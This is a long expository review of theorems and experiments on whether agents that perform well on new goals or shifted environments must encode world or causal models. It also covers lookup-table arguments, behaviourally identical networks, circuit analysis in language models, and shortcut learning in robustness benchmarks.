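Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount, and then gave them goals of depth 10 to 600. The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least trained agents on the shallowest goals and 0.031 for the most trained agents on the deepest. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict. This is encouraging because real agents are also likely to fail completely on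 some goals.

But these agents planned with a transition model they had built from experience. The recovery procedure used only their choices, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from the behavior of an agent that has one. The experiment does not test whether agents trained without an explicit model encode one. For the most trained agents, the error stopped falling at a depth of about 200, presumably because the remaining error came from the agents' own models.

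### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

At depth 1 the bound is infinite, and Richens and colleagues proved that no better bound exists for agents whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent might aim to be in the kitchen or the hall after one step. To pursue any such goal optimally, it needs only a list of the best action for each starting point and each set of target states. In an environment where all actions have the same effect, any list of actions is optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. So an investigator who has only the list can't rule out any value between 0 and 1 for the probability of any single transition.

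The list does rank the actions. If the agent turns left to reach the kitchen, turning left is at least as likely to get it there as turning right. But the list does not show whether the chances are 90 and 80 per cent or 9 and 8 per cent. With the stiff door, the investigator could raise k until the robot changed its answer, and the value of k at the switch gave the scale. The agents in the original theorem also make only one decision, but there the investigator gets a scale by mixing two environments in known proportions.

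### Why new goals do not reveal every arrow

Transition probabilities describe how the whole state changes after an action, but they may not show which parts of the new state caused which. Suppose an agent manages the clinic from the earlier example, and each month's state records whether a patient has an ulcer (Y) and whether the patient takes painkillers (X). After a certain action, such as a change of diet, the next month's records match the clinic's earlier figures, which fit both X → Y and Y → X. The agent needs only the probability of each combination of X and Y to plan for any goal, so even perfect performance on every possible goal would not show whether painkillers cause ulcers or ulcers lead patients to take painkillers.

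An agent that copes with outside changes to X does need the direction, as the original theorem shows. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that robustness to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than robustness to new goals. The comparison assumes that both agents deal with the same variables, since the original theorem covers only variables relevant to one task.

The gap narrows if the agent can prescribe painkillers itself, because the transition probabilities for that action then include the resulting ulcer rate, which depends on whether painkillers cause ulcers. Success on new goals still does not show whether the agent has learned the effects of changes it cannot make. Giving an agent hundreds of new tasks in an unchanged setting therefore does not replace testing it in a changed one.

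### Random choices and hidden states

Many trained agents choose their actions partly at random, and few see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result on new goals to both cases.

An agent's choices can be less informative when it acts at random. In the door example, a robot that tosses a coin to choose between green and red succeeds half the time. Since no robot can succeed more than 100 per cent of the time, its failure rate is never above 50 per cent, even though its choices reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half, and looks for the point at which the agent begins to favour green over red. The error bound still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but it grows without limit as the failure rate approaches one half. For the door and a hundred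 pushes, a failure rate of 25 per cent gives a bound of 0.085, compared with 0.053 for an agent that never randomises. At 49 per cent, the bounds are 0.165 and 0.064.

The extension to hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even if all states look the same to the agent. Suppose the robot is blind. It can still show a light and then move at random. With no time limit, it will eventually push the door as many times as the goal requires, and each push will succeed with probability 0.7. Moving at random is therefore as good as any other strategy, and the only choice that matters is the colour of the light. To choose well, the robot's policy must still encode the door's probability, so the same error bound applies.

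This result depends on the investigator stating the goals in terms of the true states, so that the blind robot can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred to observations, and all states looked the same, the best policy would not depend on the transition probabilities, and nothing could be recovered from it. A penalty for slowness might also invalidate the proof, because moving at random would no longer be the best strategy.

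Cifuentes also simplified the goals. In the door example with ten pushes, the original goal's two options together cover 1,024 sequences of successes and failures. The simpler goals compare just two sequences, such as getting through three times in a row and failing once. Three successes have a 34 per cent chance (0.7³) and one failure has a 30 per cent chance, so a perfect robot prefers three successes. But it prefers one failure to four successes, which have a 24 per cent chance. These two preferences place the door's probability of success between 0.68 and 0.72. For agents that do not randomise, the error shrinks as (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

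### Average performance and the limit at counterfactuals

All the results so far require an agent to do well on every goal in some set, while benchmarks usually report averages. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* replaces this worst-case requirement with one on average regret over a set of either-or goals. Regret, like the failure rate, is measured as a fraction of the best possible chance of success. The paper also allows the agent to randomize its actions.

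The proof treats each goal as a bet. If one option has a 75 per cent chance of success and the other 25 per cent, an agent that picks the wrong one with probability w has a regret of 2w/3. A regret of at most 5 per cent therefore means that it picks wrongly at most 7.5 per cent of the time. When the options are almost equally good, a wrong choice costs almost nothing, so the agent's regret says little about how it chooses. Nayebi therefore sets a cut-off γ between 0 and ½ for how far the chances must be from even, and bounds the effect of the remaining bets separately. The average error over all transitions is then at most

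t/√n + r/c + a term of order 1/n

where n is the number of trials, r is the average regret, and t and c depend on γ. At γ = ¼, t is 1.73 and c is 0.67. With 10,000 trials and an average regret of 5 per cent, the first two terms come to about 0.09. Since c is always below 1, this bound never falls below the average regret, however many trials there are. By contrast, the worst-case bound falls towards zero for any fixed failure rate below 1. An average also permits the agent to be quite wrong about a few transitions, and these may be the ones that matter.

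The recovered probabilities have causal content if choosing an action amounts to an intervention, so that nothing hidden influences both the choice and the outcome. They then give the effect of each action in each state, which belongs to the second level of Pearl's hierarchy. Nayebi proves with two small models that they do not generally determine counterfactuals, which belong to the third. The models can be pictured as two machines, each with two buttons, a lamp and a hidden coin tossed before each press. In machine 1, the lamp lights on heads with either button. In machine 2, it lights on heads with button A and on tails with button B.

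In both machines, each button lights the lamp half the time, so no experiment with the buttons can tell them apart. Suppose someone presses A and the lamp lights. If they had pressed B instead, the lamp would still have lit in machine 1, because the coin landed heads, but not in machine 2. A perfect agent could do equally well with either machine on every goal, so its policy can't contain the information about what would have happened. The exception is an environment without chance, where the state and the action determine the outcome, so knowing the effects of actions is enough to answer such questions.

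### Bets on what the agent will observe

For agents that see only part of their environment, Nayebi uses bets about future observations, which avoids the difficulty with goals stated in terms of hidden states. The agent bets for or against an event, such as a light being on after three steps. An agent with low average regret must usually bet correctly when the odds are far from even.

However, we cannot infer the probabilities from correct bets alone. In Nayebi's counterexample, a hidden fact fixed at the start determines whether the agent will see all zeros or all ones. The probability of all zeros is 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in another (the proof works for any two values between ½ and 1). Because all zeros is the more likely outcome in both environments, the best bet on any event is "yes" if a run of zeros would count as the event and "no" if it would not. A perfect agent therefore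 makes the same bets in both environments.

Nayebi fixes this by letting the agent choose between the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning. Offered a lottery with a 75 per cent chance, the agent takes it in the first environment and bets on zeros in the second. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2r + 1/(4K²), where r is again the average regret. A perfect agent has zero regret, so with ten lotteries the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05.

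A related theorem concerns the agent's memory as well as its policy. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but an event has a 75 per cent chance after one and a 25 per cent chance after the other. If the agent's memory is in the same state after both, the agent must bet on the event the same way each time, and its average regret over the two is at least one third. An agent with low regret on such pairs must therefore be in different memory states after the two histories. This result comes closer than the others to showing that an agent represents something. But the theorem counts any summary of the past on which the policy depends as "memory", and it doesn't show what form the distinction takes inside a network.

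### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that an agent normally knows some parts of its environment very well and others hardly at all, and that guarantees covering all goals are the wrong thing to look for. They consider deterministic agents whose actions depend only on the goal and the present state. They prove that if such an agent is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, possibly a very deep one, on which it does worse than that rate allows.

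Small shortfalls can compound. If an agent has 90 per cent of the best possible chance of achieving a subgoal and has to achieve it 50 times in a row, its chance of succeeding every time is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent, of the best possible. This is consistent with the work of Richens and colleagues, who assume a failure rate only up to a stated depth. But it makes their trade of depth for reliability less useful, because such an agent's failure rate may rise with depth.

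Lu and colleagues instead certify individual transitions, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on the transition in question. For the stiff door, the robot would have to choose between getting through exactly r times in n pushes and exactly r + 1 times. The higher number is the better choice when the door's probability is above (r + 1)/(n + 1). With nine pushes, the switch points fall at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, so a perfect robot's answers locate the probability to within a tenth. For a failure rate below one half, the error for a certified transition is at most

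1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

The first term shrinks as 1/n, but the second doesn't shrink with n. For the door, with a failure rate of 10 per cent, the bound at n = 100 is 0.032, compared with 0.069 from the formula of Richens and colleagues. At n = 1,000 the bound is 0.027, and their formula gives a lower value, 0.022. Certification is therefore most useful when the agent is very reliable on the transition and the goals are only moderately deep.

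To issue a certificate, the investigator must already know the true transition probability or have a good estimate of it, for example from a simulator. The procedure checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with that value, so investigators can use it to audit an agent in a known environment but not to learn about an unknown one. Lu and colleagues also proved that such a check is necessary. If an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent. An observer who assumed competence could then recover a wrong model.

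Another experiment used a 625-cell maze, with a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and a sheet of paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent regularly reached the key and then the door by a nearly optimal route, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. As in the earlier experiment, the agent planned with an explicit model learned from random movement. The result is evidence that certification can find the accurate parts of a model that an agent is known to have.

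### How much a single goal reveals

At the other extreme from agents that can pursue any goal is an agent trained for one. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, calculated how much the best policy for a single reward reveals about the environment. If all transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the answer in bits is

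(number of states) × log₂(number of actions)

The policy picks one action in each state, and by symmetry every possible policy is equally likely to be the best one. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions, as in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, has 5²⁰ possible policies, or about 95 trillion. Learning which is best gives 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. A full description of such an environment needs 1,900 independent probabilities, because each of the 100 state-action pairs has 20 possible outcomes whose probabilities add up to 1. The policy therefore provides about a fortieth of a bit per probability, so an agent can be perfect at one task and still encode very little of how its environment works.

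Testing more goals can reveal more, but only about differences that affect how well the agent does. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. Before running any robustness test, an evaluator can therefore look for two environments that differ in the causal relation of interest but in which a perfect agent would behave identically throughout the test. If such a pair exists, even a perfect score is no evidence about that relation. The two clinics are such a pair for tests that vary only the goal, and the two machines are such a pair for every test of what the buttons do.

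## Same behaviour, different internal mechanism

The theorems discussed so far show that an agent's choices can encode a causal model, or at least the probabilities of its actions' outcomes. To conclude that this model is part of the agent's internal structure, one must also show that the agent represents and uses it. Behaviour alone cannot show this, because two systems can make the same choices through different internal mechanisms.

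### What a theorem about behaviour can establish

Richens and Everitt's proof does not require the agent to carry out a computation like the investigator's, even though the phrase "world model" usually implies that one part of the system represents the environment and other parts use it to choose actions.

Decision theory has a parallel. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices between gambles satisfy certain axioms, those choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries, and is indifferent between a banana and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of an apple and a 30 per cent chance of a cherry. If an observer assigns a utility of 1 to the apple and 0 to the cherry, the banana's utility must be 0.7. That number follows from the person's choices, much as the ulcer rate of 0.4 followed from the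 agent's switch points in the clinic. But it doesn't follow that the person's brain stores the number 0.7 and multiplies it by probabilities.

Richens and colleagues explain how their result differs from Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's utilities and beliefs from its choices. The beliefs in Savage's theorem may be false, and it may even be possible to assign beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts at random. Their own procedure recovers the environment's true probabilities. An agent is very unlikely to match these by luck across many goals, so its training or design must have given it information about the environment. Their theorem therefore limits what information the agent can lack, but it does not establish what form that information takes inside the agent.

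Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. They also compare their procedure with probing. Since an agent's policy depends on its activations, anything recoverable from the policy is also recoverable from the activations, but not the reverse. For example, if an agent has learned an accurate model but plans badly with it, its poor choices could hide the model from their procedure, while a probe might still find it.

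### The lookup table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes an extreme case of this problem, a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Programmers list every conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

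Block's machine would reply sensibly to anything, but he argues that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer thought of every clever reply in advance. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence of the copier's ability. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. This implies that at least one way of producing the behaviour involves no intelligence, but not that all intelligent systems must work in the same way.

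The argument also applies to the table of best actions described earlier, which would pass any robustness test. Whoever filled in the table needed causal knowledge or a lot of trial and error, but the device that uses it only looks up rows.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects that the table need not come from programmers who imagine every reply. An engineer could start with a working computational model of a mind and automatically transform it into a table. McDermott argues that if the original program had mental states, we should be willing to grant them to the transformed version too.

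Suppose a program computes medical decisions from a causal graph, and an engineer converts it into a lookup table that gives the same decisions. The original program has an internal value for "infection", which a researcher could replace to see whether the diagnosis changes. The table contains only addresses and decisions, so it has no such value to replace. If a new strain of the disease causes fever less often, the engineer can update a few probabilities in the graph, and the program's decisions will adjust. With the table, the engineer has to recheck every row that still reflects the old relationship between infection and fever.

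Observing behaviour in more detail doesn't necessarily reveal that a machine is using a lookup table. McDermott notes that people take longer over a hard division than over a simple addition, so an interrogator could catch a machine that always replied at the same speed. But the table can store a delay with each reply. It can reproduce any measurable feature of behaviour in this way, though it becomes larger as a result.

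### The reply from size

An obvious reply is that no such table could exist. McDermott reports that Copeland and Proudfoot made this point about Block's machine, and that Dowe and Hajek proposed limiting programs to a reasonable size so that they must compress their information about the world.

For causal shifts, a table can need far more entries than a causal graph. Suppose an environment has 20 yes-or-no variables, and a local intervention can leave each one alone, swap its values, set it to "yes" or set it to "no". A table with one row for each combination of these options needs 4²⁰ rows, or about 1.1 trillion. If no variable has more than three direct causes, a causal graph needs at most eight probabilities per variable, one for each combination of its causes' values, and so at most 160 in total. Each additional variable quadruples the number of rows but adds at most eight probabilities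 to the graph. The theorem also requires good decisions under mixtures of interventions, which would add more rows.

A system with too little memory for the table must therefore do something other than store its decisions one by one. With 20 variables, however, learning the table may be a bigger obstacle than storing it. If each row held a single yes-or-no decision, the table would take up about 137 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. But a system that encountered a thousand new shifts every second would need about 35 years to encounter each one once. With 40 variables, storage becomes impossible too, since the table needs about 10²⁴ rows, while the graph needs at most 320 probabilities.

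The reply also depends on how widely testers search. If they always use the same 1,000 shifts, a lookup table with 1,000 rows can pass. They can prevent this by drawing shifts at random from the full range after training has ended. If a system handles 1,000 such shifts correctly, they can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail on fewer than 0.3 per cent of all shifts. It could still fail on about three billion of the 1.1 trillion shifts, and these failures might all involve the same rare combination of causes.

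Limited memory and broad tests rule out the full table, but they don't show that the system stores a causal graph, because many other mechanisms are compact too. Many rows of the table contain the same decision, so a list of rules can replace some of them. In the clinic where ulcers lead people to take painkillers, for instance, one rule is to guess "no ulcer" whenever the only change is that the clinic sets painkiller use for everyone. A system could also store the four switch points from that clinic (1/6, 1/6, 4/9 and 1/6) instead of the probabilities that can be calculated from them (0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2). The two sets of numbers contain the same information and take up about the same space, but a researcher looking for probabilities inside the system might not recognise the switch points.

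### Whether hard tasks force similar mechanisms

Perhaps a sufficiently hard task would rule out most of these alternatives as well. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) develops the contravariance principle, which Cao and Yamins proposed informally in 2024. The principle is that the harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size can solve it, and the more likely any two that do are to be similar in important respects.

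The claim about numbers is close to a tautology. If every system that passes one test also passes another, no more systems can pass the first than the second. A classifier that can name animals on any background can also name them on grass, but many classifiers that succeed on grass would fail elsewhere. Broad robustness tests are harder in this sense. However, a lookup table with the correct answer for every input would pass all of them, so ruling it out requires a limit on the system's size, however broad the tests are.

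Yamins and Nayebi therefore study networks with few more units than the task requires. They measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of units a layer must use to solve it. In the simplest case, a unit's output is zero when its input is below a threshold and rises linearly above it. The unit counts as used if its input goes both above and below the threshold during the task and the next layer responds to its output.

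Their theorem concerns two networks with similar layered designs that solve the same task. Suppose that, in two successive layers, a linear formula converts one network's activations into the other's without losing information. If the earlier layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 80 of them to be used, then at least 80 each match a single unit in the other network, up to a change of scale. This is because each used unit produces a kink at its threshold, and a linear formula can't remove a kink, so the kinks in the two networks have to line up. A second group of theorems shows that, for minimal networks and hard tasks, agreement in the last layer extends back through the earlier ones.

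In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi proved a related result about memory. Suppose an agent bets on rain and wind. We call a prediction clear if the chance of the event is at least 75 per cent or at most 25 per cent.

| Past events | Chance of rain | Chance of wind |
|---|---|---|
| History A | 90% | 20% |
| History B | 80% | 10% |
| History C | 15% | 85% |

An agent with low regret has to distinguish history C from A and B. A minimal memory makes only the distinctions that clear predictions require, so it treats A and B as the same. If two agents have minimal memories and their regret approaches zero on the same tests, they must group histories in the same way, and their memory states differ only in their labels. This result holds only if, whenever two histories differ in their clear predictions, some test requires opposite, confident bets after them.

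These results give some support to the idea that demanding tests constrain internal structure, but they apply only to minimal systems, and trained networks often have more units than they need. The results also concern how networks match each other, not how they match the environment, so two small classifiers trained only on photographs of cows on grass could match unit for unit while both rely on the colour of the ground. Nayebi's result also allows the conversion between the two memories to be arbitrarily complicated. Yamins and Nayebi present their linear conversion as an advance on that result, because researchers already use linear formulas to compare networks with each other and with brains.

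### Two networks with identical outputs

He and colleagues built the pair of networks mentioned earlier, one with feedback loops and one without, so that nobody could tell them apart by their outputs at a chosen delay. The network with feedback has four units. At every update, each unit reads the other three and turns on if an odd number of them are on. The four units follow this rule correctly 78, 80, 83 and 85 per cent of the time. The network without feedback is a chain whose first unit turns on at random. Each later unit copies the one before it with 69.7 per cent reliability.

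An experimenter sets the starting state, with unit 1 as the input, and reads one output unit after two updates. In the feedback network, every other unit's starting value reaches the output by two routes and cancels out, because adding the same number twice doesn't change whether a total is odd. Unit 1's value arrives by three routes, so it doesn't cancel. The output matches the input unless an odd number of the relevant units update incorrectly, so they match in 57.8 per cent of trials. In the chain, the input passes through two copying steps, and the output matches it if both steps are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is 0.697² + 0.303², which is also 57.8 per cent.

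He and colleagues use a quantity called information distance to describe which experiments can distinguish such mechanisms. It is the average evidence per trial against the closest mechanism that would make a claim false, when the experimenter divides the trials between the available experiments in the best way:

D* = max over w of [ min over rivals of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ ‖ P′ₐ) ]

Here a is a type of trial and wₐ is the share of trials of that type. Pₐ is the distribution of results under the true mechanism, and P′ₐ is the distribution under a rival mechanism that would make the claim false. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the true mechanism produces the data. If the probability of asserting the claim when it is false must be at most α, an experimenter needs on average at least ln(1/α)/D* trials to assert it when it is true.

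Suppose an internal unit is on in 80 per cent of trials under one mechanism and in 50 per cent under its only rival. Each trial then provides 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 units of evidence. An error rate of 5 per cent requires ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0 units, so the experimenter needs at least 16 trials on average.

Each output is equally likely from either network, so the log-likelihood ratio is always 0. Purely behavioural trials at this delay therefore have an information distance of zero for the claim that the network contains feedback. Any procedure with a false positive rate of at most 5 per cent will also detect real feedback at most 5 per cent of the time.

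The experimenter can avoid this problem by measuring the outputs after one update or three, when the two networks differ, or by recording all four internal units, which gives odds of 20 to 1 in about four trials. Recording internal units doesn't always settle such questions, however. He and colleagues also tried to measure how strongly the parts of a four-unit network depend on one another, using integrated information. When they left one unit unrecorded, networks whose integrated information differed by up to 1.13 bits, out of a maximum of 1.21, could produce the same one-step recordings.

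The construction also weakens the reply based on size. He and colleagues proved that every network of this general type has a twin without feedback for any chosen delay. Each time step gets its own layer of units, so the twin of a network with n units and a delay of T updates needs n(T + 1) units. For four units and 100 updates, that is 404 units. The twin grows in proportion to the delay, while the table grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a memory limit that ruled out the table could easily allow the twin.

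### Trained networks with equal accuracy

He and colleagues designed those twins to match, but ordinary training can also produce networks that behave the same and have different circuits. They trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to do the odd-or-even task described earlier on six-digit strings. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy.

The researchers then performed interchange interventions on every possible set of hidden units. They defined the circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set that carried the running count with more than 90 per cent success. The circuit size was two in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In one network, it fell from four to three during training while accuracy stayed at 100 per cent.

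The results for language models were similar. GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture had to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Paul arrived, Paul handed the key to". The right answer is the name that occurs only once. All six models were at least 98.9 per cent accurate. In each model, He and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads (components that move information between words) with outputs from a sentence that required the other name. To reach the threshold of 90 per cent success, they had to replace the outputs of three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other five models.

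Those five models were trained the same way except for their random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. At a threshold of 95 per cent, three of the models still needed two heads, but the other two needed three heads. This difference is partly one of degree, because the best pairs in those two models succeeded about 91 per cent of the time, just above the lower threshold, while the best pairs in the other three succeeded 96 to 98 per cent of the time.

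Small samples can produce false differences of this kind. In the language models, the usual practice of testing candidate circuits on 100 prompts and reading off the result led to a false claim 38 per cent of the time when the best circuit was half a percentage point below the threshold. With 2,000 prompts, the figure was still 16 per cent. Using stricter procedures on a set of larger models, He and colleagues found that recalling a country's capital took exactly two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but exactly three in the models from the same family with 0.5 and 3 billion. All three models were at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

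Networks with circuits of different sizes can still use the same algorithm. In all 30 recurrent networks, some set of units carried the running count, and changing those units changed the answer as predicted. The networks therefore used the same variable, though spread over different numbers of units. This matters for the argument from robustness because a causal model of the environment is a claim about variables such as infection and fever, and two networks with different circuits could both use the variable "infection".

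Networks that behave the same way can also use different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023), cited by He and colleagues, describes two algorithms that networks can learn for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Both place the numbers on a circle. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, so 10 + 5 gives 3 on a twelve-hour face. It can use the formula cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, which requires multiplying the coordinates of the two positions.

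The "pizza" algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers on a clock face. For 1 and 2, this point lies towards 1.5. For 10 and 5, it lies towards 7.5, on the same line through the centre. Both pairs sum to 3 on the clock, and every other pair with that sum has its midpoint on this line, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails for 3 and 9 because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. Trained networks reduce this problem by combining several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently.

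If both algorithms always give the right answer, a tester can't distinguish them from the answers alone. Recording the network's confidence as well may reveal the difference, because the pizza algorithm produces a weaker signal when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. Whether two networks behave the same can therefore depend on what the tester measures.

### Several circuits for one function

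Even within a single network, the circuit for a task may not be unique. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who listed every candidate explanation for some toy networks. They found that several circuits met the usual criteria, as did several interpretations and several ways of matching a network's parts to a causal model.

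Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their main task, the model had to continue a sequence by copying. After "A B C D" and later "A B C", for example, it should produce D. They built four sets of sequences from words or word fragments, grouped by how common these were in the training data, and a fifth control set that mixed frequencies. They ran an automated search three times for each model and set, which produced 75 circuits. The search repeatedly removed the connections between components that least affected the output.

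The circuits for rare and common words looked different, and those for rare words tended to be larger. But connections found for one frequency band also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions across the bands also worked, which suggests that the internal representations were interchangeable. A researcher who compared only the circuits' connections might have missed this evidence and concluded that the models handled rare and common words by different mechanisms.

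Makou and colleagues attribute the apparent differences to redundancy. When information can take several routes through a network, the search keeps only some of them, and a small change in the input can alter which ones. Repeated searches within the same band also produced different circuits that did the same job.

To check whether the method could detect different mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained small networks on a task in which one cue required copying from the prompt and another required recalling a memorised pair. They first disabled components directly in six of these networks and confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. The method then detected differences in both function and structure. It could still have missed very small effects in the language models, or specialisation within components.

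Whether a network has a unique circuit depends on how researchers define a circuit. He and colleagues tested all 10,296 pairs of attention heads in each of the five GPT-2 models that differed only in seed, and exactly one pair per model passed the 90 per cent threshold. They looked for the heads that carried the answer at the last word of the prompt, whereas Makou and colleagues looked for a set of connections that could perform the whole task. A network can have one smallest set of heads that carries an answer and still have many routes by which information reaches those heads.

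## What robustness tests miss: evidence from shortcut learning

The theorems assume an agent that copes with every relevant shift. A real test covers only some shifts, and it supports the first step of the argument only if systems that rely on shortcuts would fail it. Many published tests don't meet this condition because the shortcut also works on the test data.

### How shortcuts arise and survive a test

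*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) demonstrates the problem with a toy task. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but performed at chance when the positions no longer matched the shapes. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fitted the training pictures, so the data gave the network no reason to use shape, as the researchers intended.

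The rule a network learns depends partly on which rule is easiest for it to learn. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in a picture, which makes position hard to use as a cue. Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented the shortcut. Training also puts little pressure on a network to learn a second cue once the first one works. Under the usual loss function, the push that an example gives towards the right answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that answer. A cue that raises p from 50 to 95 per cent therefore cuts the push to a tenth, even if the network has learned nothing about shape.

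Testers usually split their data at random into training and test sets, so any shortcut works equally well in both. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes this point about detectors of fake news and sarcasm, where text length was the misleading cue. A shifted test set reveals a shortcut only if the shift disturbs the cue. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and relied on how common pneumonia was there. Scans from new hospitals exposed this shortcut, but blurring the scans slightly would probably have left it intact.

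A test set may also contain examples that contradict the cue, but too few to matter. If a is the share of such examples, then

accuracy = (1 − a) × accuracy where the cue is right + a × accuracy where the cue is wrong

When a is 1 per cent, a network that gets every one of those examples wrong loses only one percentage point.

### Equal scores, different rules

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured how much models with such a score can differ. They trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. On the standard test, all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

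The researchers then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose simple heuristics, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This heuristic fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On these swaps, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The copies that did well seem to differ in kind from those that did badly. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found the two groups in separate "basins", regions of low training error with higher error between them.

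D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from cases where the most accurate predictor has to use the misleading cue. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and the marks carry information that the picture of the lesion lacks. When a problem is underspecified, a predictor that doesn't use the shortcut may be just as accurate, but nothing in the training procedure favors it.

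One of their examples is an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person is infectious. The rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so early case counts cannot distinguish the two cases. Yet in the standard epidemic model, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and less than 5 per cent in the second.

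D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Average accuracy was 75.9 per cent on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Pairs of networks disagreed on about 25 per cent of ordinary photographs and 51 per cent of photographs from ObjectNet, which shows the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Some of that increase is to be expected, because the networks classified only 26 per cent of the ObjectNet photographs correctly. But their ObjectNet accuracy varied more than random errors would produce. A robustness result for one trained network may therefore not hold for a copy trained with another seed.

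### When robustness only reflects accuracy

A network can also look robust simply because it is more accurate. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy before and after various shifts. For many shifts, the results lie close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) = slope × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before) + offset

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. The line accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variance for models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, and tested on a later reproduction of it.

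Suppose the slope is 1 and the offset is −0.5. A model with 80 per cent accuracy before the shift then has 63 per cent after it, and a model with 95 per cent has 87. The second model looks about twice as robust because it loses 8 points rather than 17, but both models lie on the same line, so the shift provides no information about the second beyond its higher accuracy. It is fairer to compare a model with others that had the same accuracy before the shift.

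Miller and colleagues found that older methods fall on the same line as deep networks when accuracy under distribution shift is plotted against accuracy on the original distribution. One of these methods, the nearest-neighbour classifier, labels a new picture by finding the most similar pictures in its training data. It works much like a lookup table, so a classifier's position on the line is poor evidence that it contains a causal model.

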